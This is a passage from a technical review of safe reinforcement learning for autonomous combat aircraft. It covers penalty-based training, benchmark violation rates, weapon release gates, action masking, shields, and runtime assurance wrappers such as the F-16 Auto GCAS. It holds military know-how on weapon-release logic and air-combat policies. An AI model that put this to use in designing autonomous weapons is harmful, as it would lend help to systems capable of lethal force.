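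The penalty weight tends to lag behind the policy. It keeps rising for as long as violations exceed the allowed limit, so by the time they stop it may be far too high. The policy then becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings by also taking account of the current error and how fast it was changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still reports oscillations and frequent violations with both the original rule and the 2020 version. Its own controller cut violations by up to 74 per cent.

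A related method adds a quadratic penalty that starts to act before the cost reaches the budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the method preserves the original solution, so if training succeeds the policy still ends at the edge, with no margin.

A budget of zero causes a different problem for learned multipliers. The update depends on J_C − 0, which is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that results then depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A low value permits unsafe behaviour, while a high one can leave the policy permanently overcautious.

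Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) accounts for the budget in each update. It uses the latest batch of episodes to predict how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. Among policies close to the current one, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. If no nearby policy qualifies, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. The predictions come from limited samples and hold only for small changes, so the new policy can still exceed the budget.

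Training that ignores reward can also lead a policy to avoid a risky situation instead of learning to handle it safely. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision problem in which the only rewarding route leads through a state where one action is dangerous and another is safe. The best policy takes the route and picks the safe action. CPO never becomes more likely to take the route than it was at the start, because going there less often always reduces the cost. By analogy, an aircraft policy might learn never to fight at low altitude when it could have learned to fight there safely.

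Several newer methods aim to enforce limits in every state or every episode. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining safety budget to what the policy observes, so it can take fewer risks as the budget runs down. Once the budget is gone, every further step brings a large penalty. In theory an infinite penalty would make every episode safe, but a computer has to use a finite one. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unsafe episodes in one task, but raising it to 10,000 or more led to new unsafe episodes, probably for numerical reasons.

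Another approach gives each state its own penalty multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second neural network to set the multipliers, and warns that such a network can wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard. Wagner and colleagues keep a single cost but require each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest cost reduction available nearby. The rest of the update can increase reward, so the policy has a chance to learn the safe action before it abandons the route.

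### Violation rates in recent benchmarks

Wagner and colleagues give the clearest figures for hard limits, because they set the budget to zero and counted the episodes without any violation. They tested their method, SB-TRPO, and ten others on difficult Safety Gymnasium tasks, training each policy five times for 20 million steps. A violation means touching or moving a hazard in the push and goal tasks, leaving the permitted area in the circle task, and breaking a speed limit in the velocity tasks. The table shows the percentage of episodes with at least one violation at the end of training. TRPO-Lagrangian is like PPO-Lagrangian but uses a different underlying algorithm.

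| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 14 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Point Push | 41 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Car Push | 35 | 11 | 7 | 29 |
| Point Goal | 53 | 21 | 14 | 32 |
| Car Goal | 55 | 25 | 18 | 34 |
| Hopper Velocity | 42 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 43 | 67 | 1 | 2 |

CPO has the best overall record, largely because it did little. Its average reward was negative in the push and goal tasks and in Swimmer Velocity, and in videos of Car Goal it stayed away from the area with the hazards. SB-TRPO earned positive rewards in every task but violated the limit in about a third of the goal episodes. None of the eleven methods came close to perfect safety in the push and goal tasks.

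The most direct evidence that policies use up their budgets comes from a second experiment, in which Wagner and colleagues raised the average budget of four methods from 0 to 15. CPO's share of episodes with a violation rose from 1 to 46 per cent in Car Circle and from 1 to 99.9 per cent in Swimmer Velocity, where a violation means breaking a speed limit.

The effect was weaker in Point Goal, where TRPO-Lagrangian's rate fell slightly, from 21 to 18 per cent. Its average cost had been about 17 with a budget of zero, so raising the budget to 15 probably left no room for additional cost.

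Some methods exceed even a generous limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested navigation tasks with the usual limit of 25. Two older methods, PCPO and IPO, achieved better returns than the others in the comparison but did not find a policy that stayed within the limit.

Earlier results ranked the methods differently. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results of their time on Safety Gym, the OpenAI benchmark from which Safety Gymnasium developed. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO and related methods kept their reward high but sacrificed safety in complex tasks. Wagner and colleagues found almost the opposite for CPO, possibly because the zero budget keeps it in the mode where it ignores reward.

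Comparisons by a method's own inventors also need some caution. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to reproduce several studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they made the comparisons fair. One fault was that researchers had tuned their own method and left its competitors on default settings. Wagner and colleagues did this to a small degree: they lightly tuned their own method's one new setting and used defaults for the rest. That could make SB-TRPO look better than it is, but it would hardly explain why the method also failed in a third of the goal episodes.

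### When a policy keeps a margin, and what it costs

Noise in training produces some margin. In the rangefinder example, the policy aims 68 feet outside the limit only because it trained with the error and lost damage through it. A policy trained on exact distances, like those in the trials, would learn to aim for 500 feet, and with a 25-foot error in service it would be inside the limit half the time. A policy trained with a 25-foot error would be inside 9 per cent of the time if the real error were 50 feet. Developers therefore often vary the simulator's physics at random during training. Mestres and colleagues varied drag, thrust and delays for their drone, which then avoided obstacles in real flights. The resulting margin suits the disturbances the designer thought to include.

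Designers can also tighten the limit used in training. If the training limit is 600 feet, the policy in the example aims for about 668. It still crosses the training limit about 0.3 per cent of the time, but random errors will almost never carry it inside the real limit of 500. The average damage rate falls from 0.97 to 0.93. Most commanders would probably accept that loss, but the optimiser will not produce the safer policy unless somebody moves the limit. Tightening also does not protect against a large systematic error. If a fault made the rangefinder read 150 feet too long, this policy would be inside 500 feet about a quarter of the time.

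Mestres and colleagues prove a related result for the constraint as a whole. If the designer tightens the constraint enough to cover errors made during training in estimating the cost and how it changes with the policy, the policy will satisfy the original constraint with high probability. Their robot experiments didn't meet all the conditions of the proof, such as the one on the number of episodes per update.

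A risk-averse objective limits the average violation cost over the worst episodes, so good episodes can no longer offset bad ones. When Sootla and colleagues used one in the task of driving to a goal, the average violation cost fell from about 17 to 1, and at least nine episodes in ten had no violation. In the worst 1 per cent of episodes, the cost was still 39 or more. The policy also did less well at reaching the goal.

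A cost of 1 for touching a hazard and 0 otherwise is the same for a near miss as for staying far away. In Car Circle, Wagner and colleagues found that policies that had almost stopped violating the limit sometimes started again, which they attribute to an update that does not account for how far a policy is from the unsafe region. Mestres and colleagues used a cost that keeps falling slightly as the robot moves away from the limit, so training favours policies that stay farther away.

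In harder tasks, making a policy safer can sharply reduce its reward. In one variant of SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues raised the fraction of the available cost reduction that each update must achieve from 0.75 to 0.8. The share of Car Goal episodes without a violation rose from 40 to 62 per cent, but the average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero, fell from 5.9 to 2.3. Wagner and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying such a policy add safeguards that operate while it runs.

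## Release gates and shields that block forbidden actions

When the forbidden action is a single command, such as firing a weapon, the safeguard can be very simple. A release gate is ordinary code between the policy and the weapon. The policy can only send a request to fire, which the gate checks against the limits and either passes on or drops.

### A gate on the trigger

For limits on place, time, target class and authorisation, the check is one logical condition:

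release = request AND (p in A) AND (t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂) AND (c in K) AND authorised

Here p and t are the predicted point and time of impact, A is the permitted area, c is the class the recognition software assigns to the target, and K is the list of permitted classes. The last term is true while a valid permission covers this particular target.

Suppose the orders allow attacks on radars inside a 10-kilometre square between 14:00 and 14:30, and a controller authorises an attack on one radar until 14:20. At 14:12 the policy requests a shot. The missile needs 40 seconds and should land 3 kilometres inside the boundary, the software labels the target a radar, and the permission is current. Every condition is met, so the gate fires the missile. It misses, and at 14:22 the policy requests another shot. The location, time and target class still satisfy the orders, but the permission has expired, so the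 gate blocks the shot.

A valuable enough target could outweigh a penalty, but not a false term in the gate's condition. The logic is also small enough to test completely: five true-or-false inputs have 32 combinations, and exactly one of them releases the weapon. (The code that computes the inputs needs its own tests, and a wrong target label goes straight through.)

Limits on motion are harder to enforce than limits on firing. Software can enforce a firing limit by blocking the weapon's release, though holding fire may lose the fight. But an aircraft descending towards the hard deck will keep descending if software only blocks its last command, so something has to choose a different command early enough to keep the aircraft above the deck.

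A gated policy can still take shots that barely satisfy the limit, for instance by requesting a shot at every step until all the checks pass. If the missile can land 50 metres from its predicted point, the gate therefore needs to use an area at least 50 metres smaller on every side than the permitted one.

### Action masking and the trigger in air combat studies

When a policy picks from a list of commands, a designer can use action masking to remove the forbidden ones before it picks. The network gives each command a score, and a command's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each command's score. With scores of 0 for holding fire, 1 for the gun and 2 for a missile, the probabilities are 9, 24 and 67 per cent. To forbid the missile, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number. The missile's probability becomes effectively zero, and the other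 two rise to 27 and 73 per cent.

According to *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024), early work on the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 used masking mainly to cope with the enormous number of possible actions, rather than for safety.

The closest thing to a release gate in recent air combat research is in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026). They trained a policy to fly a simulated F-16 with missiles, a gun and countermeasures. Ten times a second, the policy sets the flight controls and chooses one of these or none. A missile launch requires a valid lock-on, which depends on range and angle, and each fight allows five missiles. The simulator masks invalid requests without using up a missile. The policy won 77 per cent of fights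 against the hardest opponent, so the mask did not prevent it from fighting well. But the launch conditions concern only whether a shot could work, and do not include target class or a human's permission. Jung and colleagues also do not report how often the policy tried to fire when it could not.

Other designs leave the trigger out of the policy. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) starts with a behaviour tree, a hand-written set of rules that selects what a fighter does next, and replaces only its engagement node with a learned policy. The policy outputs a heading and an airspeed. Hand-written rules still handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base, and training episodes end when a higher-priority rule takes over. In *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024), a simulator for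 long-range air combat, the policy commands only heading, altitude and thrust.

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) includes "launch missile" among the policy's ten commands, and *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its policies a command for the cannon. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) uses a reward of −6 for each launch to discourage wasted missiles.

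### How to compute a shield

A mask needs a list of forbidden commands for every situation. For an unauthorised shot the list is obvious. For altitude it isn't, because a descent can be legal now and still make a violation unavoidable two seconds later. A shield works out the list in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in four steps:

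1. The designer writes the limit in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. An altitude floor is G(altitude ≥ 1,000). A rule against firing just after a cancellation is G(cancelled → X not fire).
2. The designer supplies an abstract model, a coarse description with finitely many states that covers everything the real environment might do.
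3. Software combines the two into a safety game. At each step the environment makes any move the model allows, and then the system picks a command. The system loses if the rule is ever broken.
4. Software finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits a command only if it is certain to lead to a state in this region.

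A small example of the calculation divides the air above 1,000 feet into 100-foot bands, with band 1 running from 1,000 to 1,100 feet. The aircraft can climb at 100 feet per second, fly level, or sink at 100 or 200 feet per second. Each second, a command can keep the current rate or change it to the next rate up or down. Turbulence can then lower the aircraft by up to 100 feet.

The software starts with every state above the floor and deletes those from which even the best command might break the limit. The first pass deletes sinking at 100 in band 1, because turbulence could drop the aircraft through the floor even if it levels off. It also deletes sinking at 200 in band 1 or 2. The second pass deletes sinking at 200 in band 3, because pulling up there might leave the aircraft sinking at 100 in band 1, which is already deleted. A third pass deletes nothing, so the remaining states are the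 winning region.

| Vertical rate the command would produce | Lowest band where the shield permits it | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Climb at 100 feet per second | 1 | 1,000 feet |
| Level | 2 | 1,100 feet |
| Sink at 100 | 4 | 1,300 feet |
| Sink at 200 | 7 | 1,600 feet |

An aircraft in band 6 that is sinking at 100 may therefore keep sinking at that rate but may not steepen its dive. The aircraft could recover from a steeper dive in calm air, but the shield blocks it because the worst turbulence in the model would leave the aircraft sinking at 200 in band 3.

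Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same method to a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Water enters at up to 2 litres per second, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in under a second.

The game also reveals limits that no shield can usefully enforce. Suppose a rule forbids a missile from landing after the controller cancels the attack, and the missile cannot abort in flight. The environment can always cancel just after launch, so the shield can guarantee compliance only by blocking every launch. A shield can enforce a rule against launching after a cancellation, but stopping an attack after launch requires a missile that can abort in flight.

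### Before or after the policy chooses

A shield can stand in either of two places. Before the choice, it hands the policy a list of permitted commands. After the choice, it checks the policy's command and substitutes a permitted one if necessary. (Hamilton and colleagues class only pre-emptive filtering as shielding, and put substitution under runtime assurance.)

A shield that checks commands after the policy chooses them can be added to a finished policy that nobody can retrain, because the policy needs no information about the shield. In the basic design, the shield replaces a blocked command with an arbitrary permitted one, which may be a poor substitute. A blocked steep dive in band 6 could become level flight when a shallow dive would have served the policy's goal better. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the policy rank several commands, and the shield takes the highest-ranked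 safe one. In their grid world with a moving opponent, a shielded robot that proposed one action at a time settled on a suboptimal route, while one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route. A release gate hardly needs a ranking, because its only substitute for firing is to hold fire.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) compared masking with substitution in continuous control and concluded that masking seems to do better unless the permitted set is very small. Both methods kept to the permitted actions, so they differed in how well the policies performed.

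### What the guarantee assumes

The original experiments offer limited support for the guarantee. In a driving task, Alshiekh and colleagues found that the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield enforced rules about when to surface without changing the learner's score. They mostly report reward curves and don't count the unshielded learners' violations, so it is hard to tell how many violations the shields prevented.

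These were also favourable conditions. In Seaquest, the policy saw only the screen, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The guarantee holds only if such readings are correct, the machine carries out the permitted command, and the environment never does anything the abstract model excludes.

The last condition matters because the system's obligation covers only environments that fit the model. If the environment makes a move outside the model, the system wins the game by definition. Every command then counts as winning, so the shield permits all of them. In the altitude example, a level aircraft that dropped 300 feet in a second would contradict the model, and a shield built strictly by this method would stop blocking dives in the roughest air. A designer can add a fallback for this case, such as an automatic climb, but the proof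 does not cover the fallback.

A more cautious model reduces the chance of a surprise but makes the shield stricter. A more detailed model can restore some freedom, but it requires more computation. For example, a model with 20 altitude bands and four vertical rates has 80 states. Adding the positions of two aircraft on a 100 by 100 grid increases that to 8 billion, and including speed or heading would increase it further.

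### Shields that allow some risk

An exact shield blocks any command that could lead to a violation with any probability at all, unless the system can still rule the violation out afterwards. In a noisy environment that may be nearly every command. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, relax this with a threshold δ between 0 and 1. For each action a, software calculates v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the system could still achieve after taking it. The shield permits a if

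δ · v(a) ≤ v*

where v* is the value for the safest available action. If v* is 1 per cent and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with values up to 2 per cent.

The weakness is that v(a) is accurate only if the policy takes the safest option at every later step. The policy can instead use the allowance again at the next step, when the safest option may already carry a 2 per cent risk, and again at the steps after that. Five such choices could raise the risk from 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may break the limit with high probability.

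The researchers tested the shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, where a violation means a ghost catches the player. During training in a small maze with one ghost, the player won 84 per cent of games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. A game ends only in a win or a capture, so the ghost still caught the shielded player about one time in six. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the shielded player won 40 per cent of games. With four ghosts in the largest maze, it never won, though its score improved. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player. The shield for the largest maze took nearly six hours to compute on one processor core, even after the team removed everything irrelevant to safety from the model.

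*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that an exact shield, which allows no risk, can be safe without interfering with any safe policy, but that no shield can do both in general once the limit allows some risk. The proof works like this. Suppose half of all missions start north of a ridge and half start south, each side has a short cut with a 2 per cent chance of a violation, and the overall limit is 1 per cent. A policy may take the short cut on one side only, since taking both would bring the total risk to 2 per cent. But a shield on a northern mission has no information about what the policy would have done in the south. Permitting both short cuts is therefore unsafe, while blocking either one interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

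They propose a shield that starts out exact and gradually permits more. Software goes through logs of the policy's choices and adds each one to the permitted set if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The table gives results for two simulated drone deliveries among obstacles and other drones, on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells. The greedy agent ignores safety, the timid one learned to prefer safe choices, and the random one picks any available action. Each table entry shows the probability of failure, with the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed in brackets. The δ-shield is a variant that caps the added risk at a fixed amount.

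| Task and agent | Risk limit | No shield | Exact shield | δ-shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, greedy | 1% | 24% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 1.0% (22%) |
| Small, greedy | 20% | 24% | 0% (21%) | 24% (100%) | 20% (66%) |
| Small, random | 1% | 96% | 0% (72%) | 5.2% (84%) | 0% (72%) |
| Large, greedy | 5% | 91% | 0% (16%) | 0% (16%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| Large, greedy | 20% | 91% | 0% (16%) | 14% (92%) | 20% (74%) |
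| Large, timid | 1% | 1.6% | 0% (99%) | 0% (99%) | 0.4% (99%) |

The exact shield prevented all failures, but it overrode the greedy agent about four times in five. It hardly interfered with the timid agent in the large task, so how much a shield interferes depends heavily on how the policy behaves without it. The δ-shield exceeded the risk limit in two of these six cases and was sometimes as strict as the exact shield.

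The shield built from logs always kept to the limit, and with the greedy agent it used the whole risk allowance, much as constrained training does. The benefit of the allowance varied, and in the small task accepting a 1 per cent risk raised the share of permitted actions only from 21 to 22 per cent. A commander with a tolerance that low might as well use the exact shield, at least where a completely safe course exists, as it does here.

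These shields are probably fast enough for air combat. Even the slowest answered about 700 queries a second, well above the fifty commands a second in the AlphaDogfight Trials. But the larger drone model has only about 87,000 states, which is tiny for air combat. Heck and colleagues also assume that the shield's model is completely accurate and that the current state is known.

Other researchers are working on both assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) feeds noisy sensor readings into the shield, which adjusts the policy's probabilities instead of simply allowing or blocking each action. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) deal with systems that cannot fully observe their situation, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding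 by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model from data. Errors in a learned model carry over into the guarantee. Heck and colleagues say their shields could provide provable safety with such a model only if its accuracy is also formally guaranteed.

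## Runtime assurance for limits on motion

A shield needs a model with finitely many states, and for a fast aircraft that model soon becomes too large to compute. Runtime assurance works on the continuous motion instead. It monitors the aircraft's position and speed. Before the aircraft crosses a limit, it either changes the policy's command or hands over to a simple, trusted backup controller that returns the aircraft to a safe condition. The main difficulty is timing, because a fast aircraft needs a lot of room to recover.

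### How early a pull-up has to start

Suppose a policy has put an aircraft into a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, towards a hard deck at 1,000 feet. The backup controller takes one second to roll the wings level and build up the pull, then recovers at 4 g. During that second the aircraft keeps sinking at 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres.

It then follows roughly a circular arc. Gravity cancels about one of the four g, which leaves three to bend the flight path. With n for the pull in g and V for speed, the radius of the arc is

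R = V² / ((n − 1)g) = 250² / (3 × 9.81) ≈ 2,124 metres

The aircraft loses a height of R(1 − cos 30°), or about 285 metres, before it is level. With the delay, the total is about 410 metres, or 1,340 feet, so the recovery has to start near 2,340 feet to stay above the 1,000-foot deck. With the ground 1,000 feet below the deck, the aircraft would hit it if the wrapper waited until the altimeter read 1,000 feet.

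This calculation assumes constant speed and a full 1 g lost to gravity throughout the pull-up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more accurate equation, in which the nose rises at a rate of (g/V)(n − cos θ), where θ is the angle from the horizon. For this dive, that equation gives a height loss of 278 metres in the pull-up instead of 285. The circular arc therefore errs on the safe side, overestimating the loss by about 7 metres here and about 80 metres in a 60-degree dive.

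The same arithmetic works for other dives. If H is altitude, γ the dive angle and τ the delay, the height to spare is

h_safe = H − H_deck − Vτ sin γ − V²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

In any state where h_safe is zero or more, a 4 g pull-up will keep the aircraft above the deck. These states form a safe set, meaning that from each of them some available command can keep the aircraft inside the limit from then on. The table shows how much the edge of the set moves with speed and angle.

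| Speed and dive angle | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Recovery must start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s, 10° | 43 m | 32 m | 1,250 ft |
| 250 m/s, 30° | 125 m | 285 m | 2,340 ft |
| 250 m/s, 60° | 217 m | 1,062 m | 5,190 ft |
| 200 m/s, 30° | 100 m | 182 m | 1,930 ft |
| 300 m/s, 30° | 150 m | 410 m | 2,840 ft |

If an aircraft at 3,000 feet can pull at most 4 g, it can recover from a 30-degree dive without breaking the limit, but not from a 60-degree one. A harder pull enlarges the set of states from which it can recover. At 5 g, the recovery from the original dive could start at 2,110 feet. The set computed for one particular recovery is therefore usually smaller than the set of all recoverable states.

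The threshold also has to be higher by the distance the aircraft can fall between the wrapper's checks. In the original dive, that distance is 41 feet if the wrapper checks ten times a second.

### Switching to a backup controller

The oldest design is a plain switch, which engineers call the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the flying for as long as a simple, verified one could still take over. At every step, the wrapper applies this rule:

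u = u_policy if that command keeps the aircraft inside R; otherwise u = u_backup

Here u is the command that reaches the controls, and R is the recoverable set. No state in R breaks the limit, and from any state in R, the backup controller always keeps the aircraft in R. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves that the rule is safe if the aircraft starts in R, because at each step either the policy's command or the backup's keeps it there.

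Computing R can be hard, so a common shortcut is to predict the aircraft's path under the policy over the next few moments and switch only if that path breaks the limit. Miller and colleagues show that this can fail, using a three-state example in which the untrusted controller moves the system to a state that is still legal but from which both controllers lead to a violation. Predicting further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the violation can still lie beyond the end of the prediction. In the altitude example, an aircraft at 2,000 feet in the 30-degree dive will be at about 1,590 feet one second later. A one-second prediction shows no violation, so the policy stays in control, although the aircraft is already 340 feet too low for the backup to save it.

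Switching at the edge of R has the opposite fault, because it can interrupt a policy that would have stayed safe. In a second example from Miller and colleagues, the untrusted controller would leave R and return by itself on the next step, but the switching rule prevents it from leaving. Similarly, a wrapper whose backup pulls only 4 g would interrupt a policy that dives to 2,200 feet and then pulls 5 g.

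### Predicting the recovery

For a real aircraft, with lags in its controls and several limits at once, a neat formula for the safe set rarely exists. The wrapper can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state, many times a second, and check whether the simulated flight stays inside the limits. Singletary and colleagues write this as

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(φ_b(t, x)) }

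In this formula, x is the aircraft's current state, and φ_b(t, x) is the predicted state after the backup controller has flown for t seconds. The function h measures the margin left before the limit, for example the aircraft's altitude minus the deck altitude. The function h_b is zero or more only in conditions that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight above the deck. The formula returns the smallest margin during the predicted recovery, and also classifies a state as unsafe if the recovery is unfinished after T seconds.

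In the 30-degree dive at 2,500 feet, the lowest point of the predicted recovery is about 1,160 feet, so h_I is about 160 feet and the policy may keep flying. The aircraft is sinking at 410 feet per second, so it will reach the edge of the safe set in about 0.4 seconds, which is about twenty commands at the rate used in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

This prediction follows the backup controller, unlike the shortcut that Miller and colleagues criticise, so it does not require forecasting the policy. That is useful when the policy is a neural network, whose next command may be hard to predict. The prediction does depend on a good model of the aircraft and correct readings of its position.

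### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

A wrapper built on prediction has been in service on the F-16 since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g at the last instant, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. In one incident, a student with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student woke up partway through and pulled harder.

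The system waits until the last instant to pull up because doing so earlier would interfere with low flying. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

The latest public tally credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, gave it in early December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The tally may be years out of date, because Lockheed Martin's website lists the same figures beside plans for 2019 and 2020. The Air Force Research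 Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions.

Counting saves also takes judgement. The system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center considered all three definite saves, according to The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022). The services still seem convinced of the system's value. The US Navy is about to start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

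Auto GCAS is an encouraging but incomplete precedent for supervising learned policies. It shows that a wrapper can take control of a fighter from its pilot in time to prevent a crash, and that an air force will accept this. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The pilots were also trying to avoid the ground, so the system rarely had to act. A policy rewarded for low-altitude shots might fly to the edge of the safe set in every fight, and a failure rate that is tolerable for a rare emergency could then produce regular violations. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it, an ability that a designer would presumably not give to the policy.

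### The smallest possible correction

A switch discards the policy's command completely. Many newer designs change it only as much as the limit requires, using a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge, together with a rule on how fast it may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −c · h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes under command u, and c is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The allowed rate of approach falls as the aircraft nears the limit. If the aircraft always obeys the rule, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−ct), which never reaches zero.

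Suppose the policy could command its sink rate directly, and c is 0.2 per second. At 500 feet above the deck it may sink at up to 100 feet per second, and at 100 feet above the deck at up to 20. The wrapper then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

u = argmin ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −c · h(x)

It picks the permitted command closest to the policy's output. At 500 feet, a commanded sink rate of 80 feet per second passes unchanged, and one of 150 is reduced to 100.

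Real aircraft are more awkward, because the stick controls the pull and the pull changes the sink rate only gradually. At any instant, ḣ is the same whatever the policy commands, so the rule gives the wrapper nothing to correct. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, describe a standard remedy, which is to apply the rule a second time, to the quantity h_e = ḣ + c·h. For altitude this gives

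ḧ + 2cḣ + c²h ≥ 0

and the upward acceleration ḧ does depend on the pull.

In the original dive, the rule can require a harder pull than the aircraft is allowed. At 2,340 feet, the aircraft is 410 metres above the deck and sinking at 125 metres per second. With c = 0.35 per second, the rule requires an upward acceleration of 2 × 0.35 × 125 − 0.35² × 410, or about 37 metres per second squared, which takes a pull of about 5.3 g in a 30-degree dive. If the aircraft is limited to 4 g, no permitted command satisfies the rule, even though a 4 g pull-up would still clear the deck. Changing c might avoid the problem in this dive but cause it in another.

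Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that capping the command, or relaxing the rule so that a solution exists, loses the formal guarantee. They tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in simulations where an aircraft had to avoid other aircraft and a geofence, a map boundary it must not cross. More advanced methods build the aircraft's limits into the function, for example by using the predicted recovery h_I as the barrier.

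Several limits can also conflict. An aircraft close to the deck with another aircraft just above it may be unable to satisfy both its altitude and its separation rule. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, deal with this by letting the wrapper relax chosen rules at an enormous price:

u = argmin ‖u_policy − u‖² + Σ p_i δ_i², subject to ḣ_i(x, u) + α(h_i(x)) ≥ δ_i

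A negative δ_i relaxes rule i, and α is an increasing function such as c·h. The weight p_i is very large, and might be 10¹², so that the wrapper relaxes rules only when they cannot all be satisfied at once. At least one rule must not be relaxable. McQuinn and colleagues recommend allowing relaxation only for low-priority rules or those the designer is willing to see broken. Someone therefore has to rank the limits in advance, and any rule that can be relaxed is no longer a hard limit.

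### Blending the two commands

Guardrails, the wrapper that Singletary and colleagues built, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

λ rises from almost zero far inside the safe set, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup does. If β were 0.005 per foot, λ would be 0.08 with 500 feet to spare and 0.61 with 100 feet. If the pilot commanded 1 g and the backup commanded 4 g, the blended command would be about 1.2 g at 500 feet and 2.8 g at 100 feet.

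Blending takes little computation because it needs only the value of h_I. A barrier filter based on h_I must calculate how the whole predicted recovery would change with each part of the aircraft's state, which takes a lot of computation for a detailed model.

The wrapper interferes more than necessary because λ depends on the aircraft's position and motion but not on the pilot's command. Near the edge, the wrapper therefore dilutes even a harmless command, which a smallest-correction filter would leave unchanged.

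### The Guardrails flights on the X-62A

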